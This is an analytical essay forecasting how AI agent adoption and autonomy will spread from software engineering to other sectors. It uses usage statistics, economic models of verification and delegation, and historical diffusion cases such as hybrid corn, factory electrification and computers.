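# Forecasting how AI agent autonomy spreads from software engineering to other sectors

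## What is being forecast, and why software engineering is the starting point

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, change files, operate a web browser or send messages, and can string many such actions together to carry out one instruction. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale and are still the heaviest users, which makes software engineering the lead sector. Companies now also sell agents for finance, sales, customer service and general office work. Forecasts of how far and how fast these will spread have only a short record to draw on. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its own, Codex, two months later.

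### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to a question with text, and the person has to act on it. Suppose a customer of a scheduling program reports that meetings exported to a spreadsheet show the wrong date for anyone in Tokyo. The developer describes the problem to a chatbot, which explains how time zones cause such errors and might offer a corrected function. The developer still has to find the right file, paste in the code, run the program and check for problems.

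A coding agent starts from the bug report and the repository, the folder that holds all the project's code. It searches for the export function, opens the files involved and drafts a plan. It writes a small test that reproduces the wrong date, edits the function, and then runs the project's test suite, a set of short programs that check whether the software still works. If two old tests now fail because the reminder emails relied on the same function, the agent reads the error messages, revises its edit and runs the tests again. When all the tests pass, it delivers a commit, a packaged set of changes, which the developer reviews and accepts or sends back. Each search, edit and test run is a tool call, the usual unit for counting what agents do.

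SWE-bench, a benchmark built by researchers at Princeton, consists of real problem reports from public Python projects, and a system succeeds if its patch passes tests it has not seen. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, reports that the best result rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 78.4% in April 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the later one comes from a subset that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers filtered for solvability in 2024, but filtering can explain only a little of such a large rise.

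The line between chatbot and agent is less clear in practice than in the example. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied usage records at OpenAI and found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT, which can search the web and run code, involved at least one tool. The number of "agent users" therefore depends a good deal on how the term is defined.

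Definitions of an agent also differ. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on scoring agents by inspecting their code, defines them as systems that "can achieve complex goals autonomously". Under that definition, a closely supervised system barely counts as an agent, and we couldn't ask how much autonomy people give their agents. The definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only tools and actions, so agents can vary in autonomy. Autonomy here means how much an agent does and decides without a person approving each step. It depends on the model, the user and the product's settings. The same agent can run with a person approving every command or with no approvals at all.

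### How many, how much, how freely

A prediction that finance "will be where coding is now in two years" could be about adoption, meaning that a person or firm starts to use the technology, about how much work users hand over, or about how much autonomy they give the agent while it does that work. Diffusion is the broader term for the spread of both adoption and depth of use across people, firms and sectors over time. These quantities need not rise together. An accounting firm could give every employee an agent and find that most of them use it once a week to tidy a spreadsheet. An insurer could pass nearly every claim through an agent and still have a clerk approve each payment.

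Usage records already show a gap between the share of people who use agents and the share of output that agents produce. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active users with personal OpenAI accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the whole group's output, measured in tokens, the small units in which models read and write text. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output. Tokens are a crude measure of work, because an agent uses many of them on commands and intermediate steps that a chatbot never writes. Even so, agents look like a niche product among individuals only if a forecaster counts users rather than output.

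AI agents can also do a large share of the work without a matching degree of autonomy. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's stock-market filing, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). That same month, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These are shares of different totals, since research involves much besides code, but a laboratory can evidently hand over nearly all its code-writing while its staff still direct most of the work.

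Autonomy can fall while adoption rises. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Then the number of users doubled in about six weeks, and the longest stretches got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspected that the newcomers were part of the reason, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Average autonomy may therefore fall for a while in a sector that adopts agents quickly, because many of its users are beginners.

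Model capability does not fully determine how much autonomy users grant, either. Anthropic compared its longest stretches of autonomous running time with an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the model of the time had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the two numbers measure different things, minutes of running time and hours of human effort, but still concluded that users were granting less autonomy than the models could handle. It called this gap a "deployment overhang". A capability test therefore gives forecasters something like a ceiling on useful autonomy, but not the actual level.

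### Coding agents in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. At Anthropic, its share of merged code (code that engineers accept into the product) rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, its share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026, with engineers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In January 2026, some engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying that AI wrote all of their own code, in interviews and posts that Nolan (2026) collected in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*.

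Such percentages depend on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away. The laboratories also don't represent the whole industry, for which nobody has measured the share. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

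Coding agents are widely used outside the AI laboratories, and their use is growing. A 2026 Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents at different dates. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes came back for revision, so only part of the gain reached finished software. Even in the leading sector, human review therefore limits how much finished software agents add.

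### Pace, order, both or neither

The lead in coding could predict the pace of diffusion elsewhere, the order in which sectors follow, both, or neither. Pace is the time a sector needs to go from one level of use to another, such as from 10% of firms using agents to 50%. Order is the ranking of sectors by when each reaches a given level.

Forecasters can use the pace of coding to predict the pace of other sectors if those sectors start later and then climb about as steeply. Predicting the order in which sectors will follow is harder, because data from one sector can't rank the others. The forecaster has to identify the feature that put software first, then rank the other sectors by how much of it they have. If software came first because its output is easy to check, bookkeeping should come well before legal advice, since accounts must balance. If it came first because programmers build agents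 and made the tools they wanted, its lead implies very little about the order of the other sectors.

Most forecasts rest on one of two readings of the coding record. In the preview reading, coding is an early look at all work done on a computer. The loop in the Tokyo example (read the files, plan, act, check, revise) is not specific to programming, and an agent that can write code can use code to edit a spreadsheet or query a customer database. Growth figures offer some support for this reading. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside the original audience of developers. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, as described in Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, early adoption of Cowork, an agent for office work, was ahead of Claude Code's at the same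 age. Both comparisons make adoption outside coding look a little stronger than it is, because growth from a small base looks fast and Cowork, released in January 2026, was sold to customers who already knew about agents from Claude Code.

On the special-case reading, software is unusual because its raw material is text on a computer, most mistakes can be undone before release, and a test suite can check the work quickly. Anthropic called it an open question whether other fields would repeat software's adoption curve, because the effort of checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance could slow the growth of trust. Spending fits this reading, since business users who do not code spend an average of under $75 a month, according to Rijo's account of the prospectus. But their tasks might also need less computation, so low spending is weak evidence about the value of the work.

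Chen and Stratton's result partly supports both sides. If review slows output in software, where tests are plentiful, it should slow output more in sectors that have none. But firms have adopted coding agents in large numbers despite the burden of review, so the work of checking may limit the benefits of agents in other sectors without preventing their adoption.

Current data don't distinguish a sector that is late to adopt agents from one where adoption will stall, since both show low use. Anthropic found that about half of agent tool calls on its platform were for software, and took this as a sign of "the early days of agent adoption". The Decoder headlined its coverage of the same study *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Late sectors can be told apart from stalled ones only once their use begins to rise.

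A forecaster can apply different readings to adoption and autonomy. Coding could be a good preview of adoption, since a subscription costs little to try, but a poor preview of autonomy, which can't spread until someone can check the results or take the blame for them. On this view, Cowork's growth is compatible with small bills among office users, because growth reflects how many people use agents and bills reflect how much work they hand over.

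### The evidence and what it can answer

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Which features of software made agents pay there first, and which sectors share them? | Gives no dates |
| History of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many sectors came to use | How long did other sectors usually lag behind the first heavy users? | Agents may differ from earlier machines |
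| Controlled tests | Can agents do the work of other sectors, and how reliably? | Leaves out whether anyone will let them |
| Usage records | Who uses agents now, for what, and with how much supervision? | Each covers one provider's customers |
| Surveys of firms and workers | What share of each sector has adopted? | Respondents differ on what counts as an agent, and depth of use is hard to report |
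| Sector cases | What speeds or blocks deployment in a particular line of work? | One firm's experience may not carry over |
| Published forecasts | Which assumptions produce a fast or a slow path? | Inherit the weaknesses of the data behind them |

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses configuration files on GitHub to build an index of agent adoption by occupation, which offers some evidence about the order in which agents spread. The index correlates more closely with whether current AI tools can handle an occupation's tasks than with wages or education. GitHub overrepresents technical people in every occupation, so the index may overstate adoption in the occupations with the most programmers.

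The other paper, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), covers AI of all kinds across 19 sectors of the American economy. The share of firms in a sector that used AI before 2022 correlates at 0.89 with the share using it in 2025–26, so early adoption strongly predicts the order of sectors without any evidence from coding agents. This may reflect how digital a sector already was rather than anything specific to AI, because the same early share correlates at 0.92 with the use of cloud computing, and 19 sectors are too few to separate the two. A forecaster could get much of the ranking from which sectors were already digital, so evidence from coding agents is useful for forecasting the order only if it improves on that ranking.

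## Why agents took hold in coding first

There are five serious explanations for software's lead. Programmers can check code with little effort. AI companies can train models on it automatically. The people who built agents were programmers themselves. Developers can undo mistakes before release. And an agent that writes code can use it to do other work. Each explanation implies that different sectors will adopt agents next.

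### Code is cheap to check

A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles into a running program, and often within minutes whether it passes the project's tests. Someone who asks an agent for a market analysis has no such automatic check and has to read it. The verification cost of a task is the time and skill needed to check an agent's work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of verification as the main limit on what agents will do. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it takes a person's time. They argue that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the output in seconds. If they are right, agents should next take over work with a built-in check, such as bookkeeping or payroll,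 where a separate program can recompute the results. Legal advice and business strategy would come late.

Agents may still spread to sectors where checking their work is expensive. Catalini and his co-authors also describe a "runaway risk zone" of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, where competition pushes firms to use the output unchecked. Their argument is theoretical, but it raises the possibility that sectors with poor checks might adopt agents carelessly rather than slowly.

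Code is also harder to check than it looks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Human review is slower than automated testing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software vendor Faros AI on 1,255 teams, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), but review time rose by 91%. Programmers adopted agents anyway, so to do the same, other sectors probably need only checks that catch enough of the serious errors.

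### When delegation pays

A short calculation shows how checking and errors interact. Let p be the chance that an agent does a task correctly, V the value of the task (say, what a firm saves by not having a person do it), c the cost of checking, d the chance that checking catches an error, and L the loss from an error that gets through. The expected gain from delegating is

gain = pV − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

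The formula leaves out the agent's running cost and assumes that a caught error earns nothing, because a person then does the work at the usual price. For an illustrative coding task with p = 0.8, V = 100, c = 10, d = 0.9 and L = 20, the gain is 80 − 10 − 0.4, or about 70. For an illustrative contract with the same p and V but c = 60, d = 0.6 and L = 2,000, it is 80 − 60 − 160, or −140. The agent succeeds equally often at both tasks, so a benchmark of success rates would show no difference.

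Even if checking were free, the gain from delegating the contract would be −80. With the other numbers unchanged, delegation breaks even if the loss from a missed error falls from 2,000 to 250, if checking catches 95% of errors, or if the agent succeeds about 96% of the time. Smaller improvements can also be enough in combination. For example, a review that costs 30 and catches 90% of errors gives a gain of 10. Delegating a routine non-disclosure agreement, where a missed error might cost only 200, already gives a gain of 4. Delegation can therefore pay off for only some of the work within a sector.

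Some people are trying to raise d in law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating legal claims into a formal language, having a program check them as proof checkers do in mathematics, and blocking any output that fails. This suits rules with one right application better than questions with several defensible interpretations, which are common in law.

Courts have raised L by punishing lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing because skipping the check costs more than doing it. Physicians also review the hospital summaries that AI drafts. Sectors like these can use AI widely while giving it little autonomy.

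### Training by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Code suits this method because test suites can score attempts automatically. Wei argues more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument and added that the model must be able to start over and make many attempts efficiently.

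Tasks that are easy to check are often easy to train agents on, but a task can have one property without the other. A user checks one result after the agent has finished, whereas an AI company needs automatic scores for many practice attempts. A power-grid simulator could supply those scores even if no operator had time to check a live decision before it took effect.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned the idea into a ranking of American occupations, the RL Feasibility Index. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do, and had a language model score them. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, received zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features:

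- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the AI can observe
- how varied the task is
- how long the chain of decisions is
- how fast and detailed the feedback is
- whether programs can operate the tools
- whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect

The index averages the eight ratings, rescales them to run from 0 to 100, and weights each task by its importance to the occupation.

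Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1. Proofreaders, payroll clerks, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks all score above 70. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, business and financial occupations 50.4, and construction 7.6.

Some monitoring and control jobs, such as power plant operator, air traffic controller and railroad conductor, rank much higher on this measure than on an older one by Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. These workers handle little text, so a language model saves them little time. But their work suits reinforcement learning because they choose from a limited set of actions, their decisions rarely depend on a long chain of earlier ones, and instruments show the results immediately.

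The rankings barely change when other language models do the scoring, with correlations of about 0.97. It is less certain that they predict adoption, though there is some support. The GitHub index in *Who Delegates to AI?* correlates at 0.56 with an earlier version of the RL Feasibility Index, compared with 0.26 for a measure of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. However, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that a training environment is a fixed cost, worth paying only for tasks done at sufficient scale, and that law and wages also affect whether automation happens.

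Ease of training is also not enough to explain software's lead. If it were, payroll would be much closer behind. Computer occupations average only three points more than office support on trainability, and several clerical jobs score higher than every programming job. Yet software accounts for about half of agent tool calls on Anthropic's platform.

### Programmers built for themselves

Part of that gap may reflect where AI companies put their effort. Their programmers could test a coding agent on their own work every day and tell at once whether it was any good. Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, describes two laboratories "throwing everything they had" at code. He says this effort produced results in November 2025, when GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold from code that mostly worked, under close attention, to code that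 did what the user asked almost every time.

If this explanation is right, agents should spread next to work that programmers understand, such as IT support, data analysis and technical writing, and then to whatever AI companies decide to invest in. Ten of the twenty highest-scoring occupations in the GitHub index are computer jobs, which fits the first part of this prediction, but the index's bias towards technical people would produce that pattern anyway.

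The same bias complicates another of its findings. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the index falls as pay rises, but it rises with pay in other occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* suggests that highly trained professionals may do work that is hard to write instructions for in advance, or may choose how quickly to write their routines down. The pattern could also arise because some of these professionals, such as surgeons, rarely post files on GitHub.

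A company can redirect its training budget in a few months, so if this explanation is right, a forecaster would learn less from the properties of the work than from the company's spending plans.

### Developers can undo mistakes

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how software teams normally work. A developer makes changes on a branch, which is separate from the main code, and records them as commits that the team can reverse. Colleagues review the proposed changes in a pull request and may ask for revisions before merging it. The team packages the code into a release only later. An agent's mistake can pass through all these stages without harming a customer, which keeps L small in the delegation formula. This protection weakens after release, because restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't recover deleted data or make a leaked password secret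 again.

Agents should therefore spread next to work that has a draft stage, including reports, marketing copy, product design and financial models. They should reach payments, medical treatment and the operation of machinery later. Power plant operation should also come late because a wrong setting takes effect immediately, even though the job may be easy to simulate and therefore to train agents on.

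Reversibility may differ more clearly between steps within a job than between sectors. A law firm can let an agent draft a brief long before it lets an agent file one. The evidence so far can't isolate the effect of reversibility, because software work is both easy to reverse and easy to check.

### Code is a general tool

People already use coding agents for a good deal of office work. The most direct evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig and colleagues. Between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The study counted a session as a "verified success" if a classifier judged it successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified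 success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

If generality explains coding's lead, agents may enter most computer-based work at about the same time, with only physical work coming later. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups of Claude Code users outside software, which seems to conflict with the view that agents spread first to checkable work. But these users had chosen a coding tool, and they may have been using it for the most checkable parts of their jobs. A lawyer whose agent writes a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts counts as a legal user, although the agent is programming. A working script is little evidence of whether an agent can negotiate the contracts.

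### Chains of steps

A single task is often too small a unit for these comparisons, because jobs consist of sequences of steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can assign each step to a person or to AI. If AI does several consecutive steps, a person checks only the last result. The worker retries until that result is right, so the worker's expected time is the time for one check divided by the chance that all the steps succeed.

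In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking the last one takes 4 units. Giving AI only the last step takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or about 35.4 units. Giving it all three takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 15.6, even though AI usually fails at the middle step. Considered alone, the middle step would take less time if a person did it, but giving it to AI means the work doesn't have to stop for a person partway through.

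The order of the steps matters too. In another example, two steps suit AI moderately well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, at a cost of 28. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, one check covers both and the cost falls to about 24. Agents should therefore reach insurance offices, where reading a form, looking up a policy and calculating a payment might happen in a row, sooner than hospital wards where digital steps alternate with physical ones.

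Real workflows show some of this pattern. AI does a step more often when it also does the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same number of AI-suitable steps, those where these steps are scattered use less AI. A language model had to supply the order of the steps for many occupations, but the results also hold for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

The model also implies that better AI may change little until it is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps, and then the firm hands over a whole block of steps at once. A sector's use of agents could therefore look stalled shortly before it jumps.

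The model is probably too optimistic about work that is hard to check, because it assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. Its formula would favour delegating the contract in the earlier calculation, at a cost of 60/0.8 = 75 against a value of 100. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a reviewer who can check only a fixed amount of a document. As the document grows, a clean partial check is weaker evidence that the whole is right. A reviewer who checks ten claims at random has a 50% chance of finding a single error in a document with 20 claims, but only a 10% chance in one with 100. A software team can rerun its whole test suite after every change, which makes long chains of steps safer in code than in a long report.

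### Human bottlenecks and supervision

Handing over more steps to AI also doesn't guarantee much more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted AI tools, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone raised commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

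They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code raises finished output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. They warn that their estimates may not apply outside software.

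Agents also need people who can direct them. In the typical session that Anthropic studied, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

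Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In the delegation formula, an expert raises p by giving better instructions and d by noticing errors. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a sector doesn't need its best specialists to supervise agents, only people who know the work. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Claude rated users' expertise partly from how often they corrected it or it corrected them, and a session that was going well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of expertise shrinks, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply the judgment themselves.

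### Where the predictions differ

Bookkeeping and payroll are poor tests of these explanations, because agents should gain autonomy there early whether ease of checking or ease of training matters most. Control rooms are a better test, since autonomy should come early if ease of training matters most and late if reversibility does. Marketing copy is easy to revise but has no objective test of quality, so early autonomy there would be evidence that reversibility matters more than ease of checking. Legal work would adopt agents late if ease of checking sets the order, but could adopt them early if the generality of code does.

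| Explanation for coding's lead | Likely next | Likely late | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is cheap to check | Bookkeeping, payroll, tax preparation | Legal advice, business strategy | Agents working unsupervised just as early where no objective check exists |
| AI companies can score practice attempts automatically | Data entry, claims processing, then some control rooms | Executive, creative and physical work | Clerical jobs staying far behind jobs with lower feasibility scores |
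| Programmers built agents for themselves | IT support, data analysis, technical writing, then wherever AI companies invest | Fields with few technical staff | Fast uptake far from programming without special investment |
| Developers can undo mistakes | Drafting reports, marketing copy, design, financial models | Payments, medical treatment, live control of machinery | Agents acting alone in live operations as early as in drafting |
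| Code is a general tool | Most computer-based work at about the same time | Physical work | Long gaps between equally digital sectors |

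## How earlier general-purpose technologies spread between industries

The explanations for software's lead imply different predictions, most of which can't be tested yet because agents are too new. Some industries also adopted electricity and computers before others, and enough time has passed to check how well adoption in those industries predicted adoption in the rest.

Economists call both electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for the term in 1995. A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) use these criteria to compare electricity with computing in *General Purpose Technologies*. Most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so general-purpose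 technologies differ from others in degree.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, classify AI as a general-purpose technology, and the wide range of jobs it could affect supports this. But nobody can be sure that a young technology will spread to most sectors, and agents are still concentrated in software. Arguing that agents will spread because they are a general-purpose technology is circular, since spreading to most sectors is part of what makes a technology general-purpose.

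### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

The standard tool for describing how a technology spreads comes from farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to seed that breeders produced by crossing inbred lines of corn. Hybrid seed has one use, so it is not a general-purpose technology, but states switched at different times and speeds, much as sectors do. For each of 31 states, Griliches fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids:

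P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and b is the slope, which sets the speed of adoption. The constant a shifts the curve earlier or later. Griliches converted a into a date, the "origin", by finding when P reached a tenth of the ceiling. That happens when a + bt = −2.2, so the origin is (−2.2 − a)/b.

For Iowa, with years counted from 1940, a is about 2.23, b is 1.02 and K is 1. The formula gives 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, close to the 6% and 90% that Iowa's farmers actually planted.

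The yearly increase in P is b × P × (1 − P/K). It is small at first because P is small, and small at the end because little acreage remains to convert. A state takes about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling (K) if the slope (b) is 1.0, and about eight years if the slope is 0.5.

| State | Reached a tenth of its ceiling | Slope | Years from 12% to 88% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
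| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4 | 100% |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 6 | 97% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 7 | 78% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8 | 80% |

The curve describes adoption without explaining it. Griliches later remarked that time is "essentially exogenous" in it, so adoption rises over time whatever happens to prices or seed quality. Griliches estimated the ceilings by eye, from data that covered most of the rise. A forecaster who fits the curve early has to guess the ceiling, and the projection depends heavily on that guess.

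Griliches explained the differences between states in the adoption of hybrid corn mainly by profit. Seed producers were responsible for the late starts. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, because a plant suited to Iowa's growing season might do badly further south. Companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn and were cheap to reach. In the Corn Belt, salesmen called on each farm, whereas southern farms grew so little corn that companies sold seed through stores. Good hybrids did not reach the South until the mid-1940s.

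Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where switching was more profitable. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, put the advantage of hybrids at about 15–20% more corn per acre almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest where yields were already high. An extra 15% adds 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 on one that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more by switching. Where profits were low, hybrids also reached a lower final share of acreage. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, they levelled off at 30–60% because they were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

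Farmers on poor corn land were usually poor themselves, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of profit on adoption from the effects of poverty or schooling. Griliches's best evidence that profit mattered came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not poor but still adopted hybrid corn slowly.

Iowa's adoption curve was a poor guide to how fast other states would switch. A forecaster in 1940 who applied it to Tennessee would have expected most of the switch to take four years, but it took twelve. States that started later usually switched more slowly too, with a correlation of −0.62 between a state's start date and the slope of its adoption curve. Georgia was one exception, starting five years after Tennessee but switching faster.

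Similarity to the Corn Belt tracked the order in which hybrids reached the states much more closely than the density of corn growing did. Griliches measured similarity by the fraction of inbred lines from the Corn Belt in the pedigrees of each state's recommended hybrids. This fraction had a correlation of −0.89 with the date of origin, compared with −0.44 for the density of corn growing. Hybrids also spread faster east and west than north and south, because the length of the growing season depends largely on latitude. However, the pedigrees date from 1956, when the spread was nearly over, and Griliches could not separate the effect of similarity from the effects of other variables correlated with it.

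If agents spread like hybrid corn, a sector would start using them once a company built an agent that fit the sector's records, rules and software. Data analysts can use a coding agent almost unchanged, so they would start early. Hospital administrators would have to wait until a company judged their market large enough to justify a separate product. Low use among administrators might then reflect a lack of suitable agents rather than reluctance.

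Where hybrid corn was invented seems to have mattered less than the size of the market. Donald Jones worked out the practical method of producing hybrid seed in Connecticut in 1918, but large-scale production began in the Corn Belt, which grew far more corn. Agents originated in software, which is also a large market for them, so forecasters can't tell from its lead which factor matters.

### Electricity in factories

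The economic historian Paul David made electric power the standard comparison for computers. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he drew a parallel between the two to explain why rapid innovation in computing was adding so little to measured productivity. In a shorter 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1900, about two decades after Edison's light bulb.

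Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity provided about 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. According to Esposito and Zhang, motors supplied a tenth of factory power in 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened. Adoption was fastest between 1899 and 1919 and levelled off around 1929.

Many factories electrified in two steps. Around 1900, textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried its power to the looms and spinning machines. Motors for individual machines spread after 1915, along with central power grids, and measured productivity began to rise only then. Economists call this delay the productivity J-curve. A similar productivity gap could open between offices that give staff an agent for their existing spreadsheets and offices that reorganise the work around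 agents, although both would count as adopters.

To see whether the leading industries stayed ahead, Jovanovic and Rousseau ranked 15 manufacturing industries by the share of their horsepower that was electric in each of seven years between 1889 and 1954. A rank correlation of 1 between two years means the order did not change, and 0 means the earlier order did not help predict the later one. The correlation was 0.71 between 1889 and 1899, 0.92 between 1899 and 1909, and 0.64 between 1889 and 1929.

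The conclusion that the order of industries changed little is fair for any single decade, but a correlation of 0.64 over forty years leaves room for several industries to change places. The 1889 ranking is probably the least reliable, because factories had so little electric power then that a few purchases could move an industry up the list.

The industries also electrified at nearly the same time, and the gap between them was widest around 1919. The first factories to install motors were therefore a reasonable guide to how other factories, which already ran on mechanical power, would electrify. Heavy users of steam, such as the rubber and metal industries, were among the quickest to switch.

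Early adopters were a poor guide to the rest of the economy. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it had reached the cities. Power companies had to run lines to farms, much as seed companies had to breed corn for the South. For agents, the closest equivalent to those farms would be a sector whose records are still on paper or in systems that software can't reach.

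### Computers and the industries that make them

Computers spread less evenly. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured computer equipment and software as a share of the capital stock in 62 sectors from 1960 to 2001. They date the start of the computer era to 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor. By 1975 the share had passed 5% in six sectors, but some others did not adopt computers substantially until after 1985, more than a decade later. The overall share was still rising when the data ended.

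Even so, the ranking of sectors persisted. The rank correlation was 0.65 between 1961 and 1971 and rose with each decade, reaching 0.91 between 1991 and 2001. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe these correlations as even higher than electricity's, but the correlation between 1961 and 2001 was slightly lower than electricity's, at 0.56.

*Execution and Evaluation* finds that a sector's early use of AI correlates at 0.89 with its use in 2025–26. Sector rankings for electricity and computers were about as stable over ten years, so persistence over a few years is not peculiar to AI. A ranking of sectors by their current use of agents could be a decent forecast for the early 2030s and a much weaker one for the 2050s.

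But such a ranking needs data from every sector. A forecaster in 1975 who knew only which six sectors were ahead would have known nothing about the order of the other 56.

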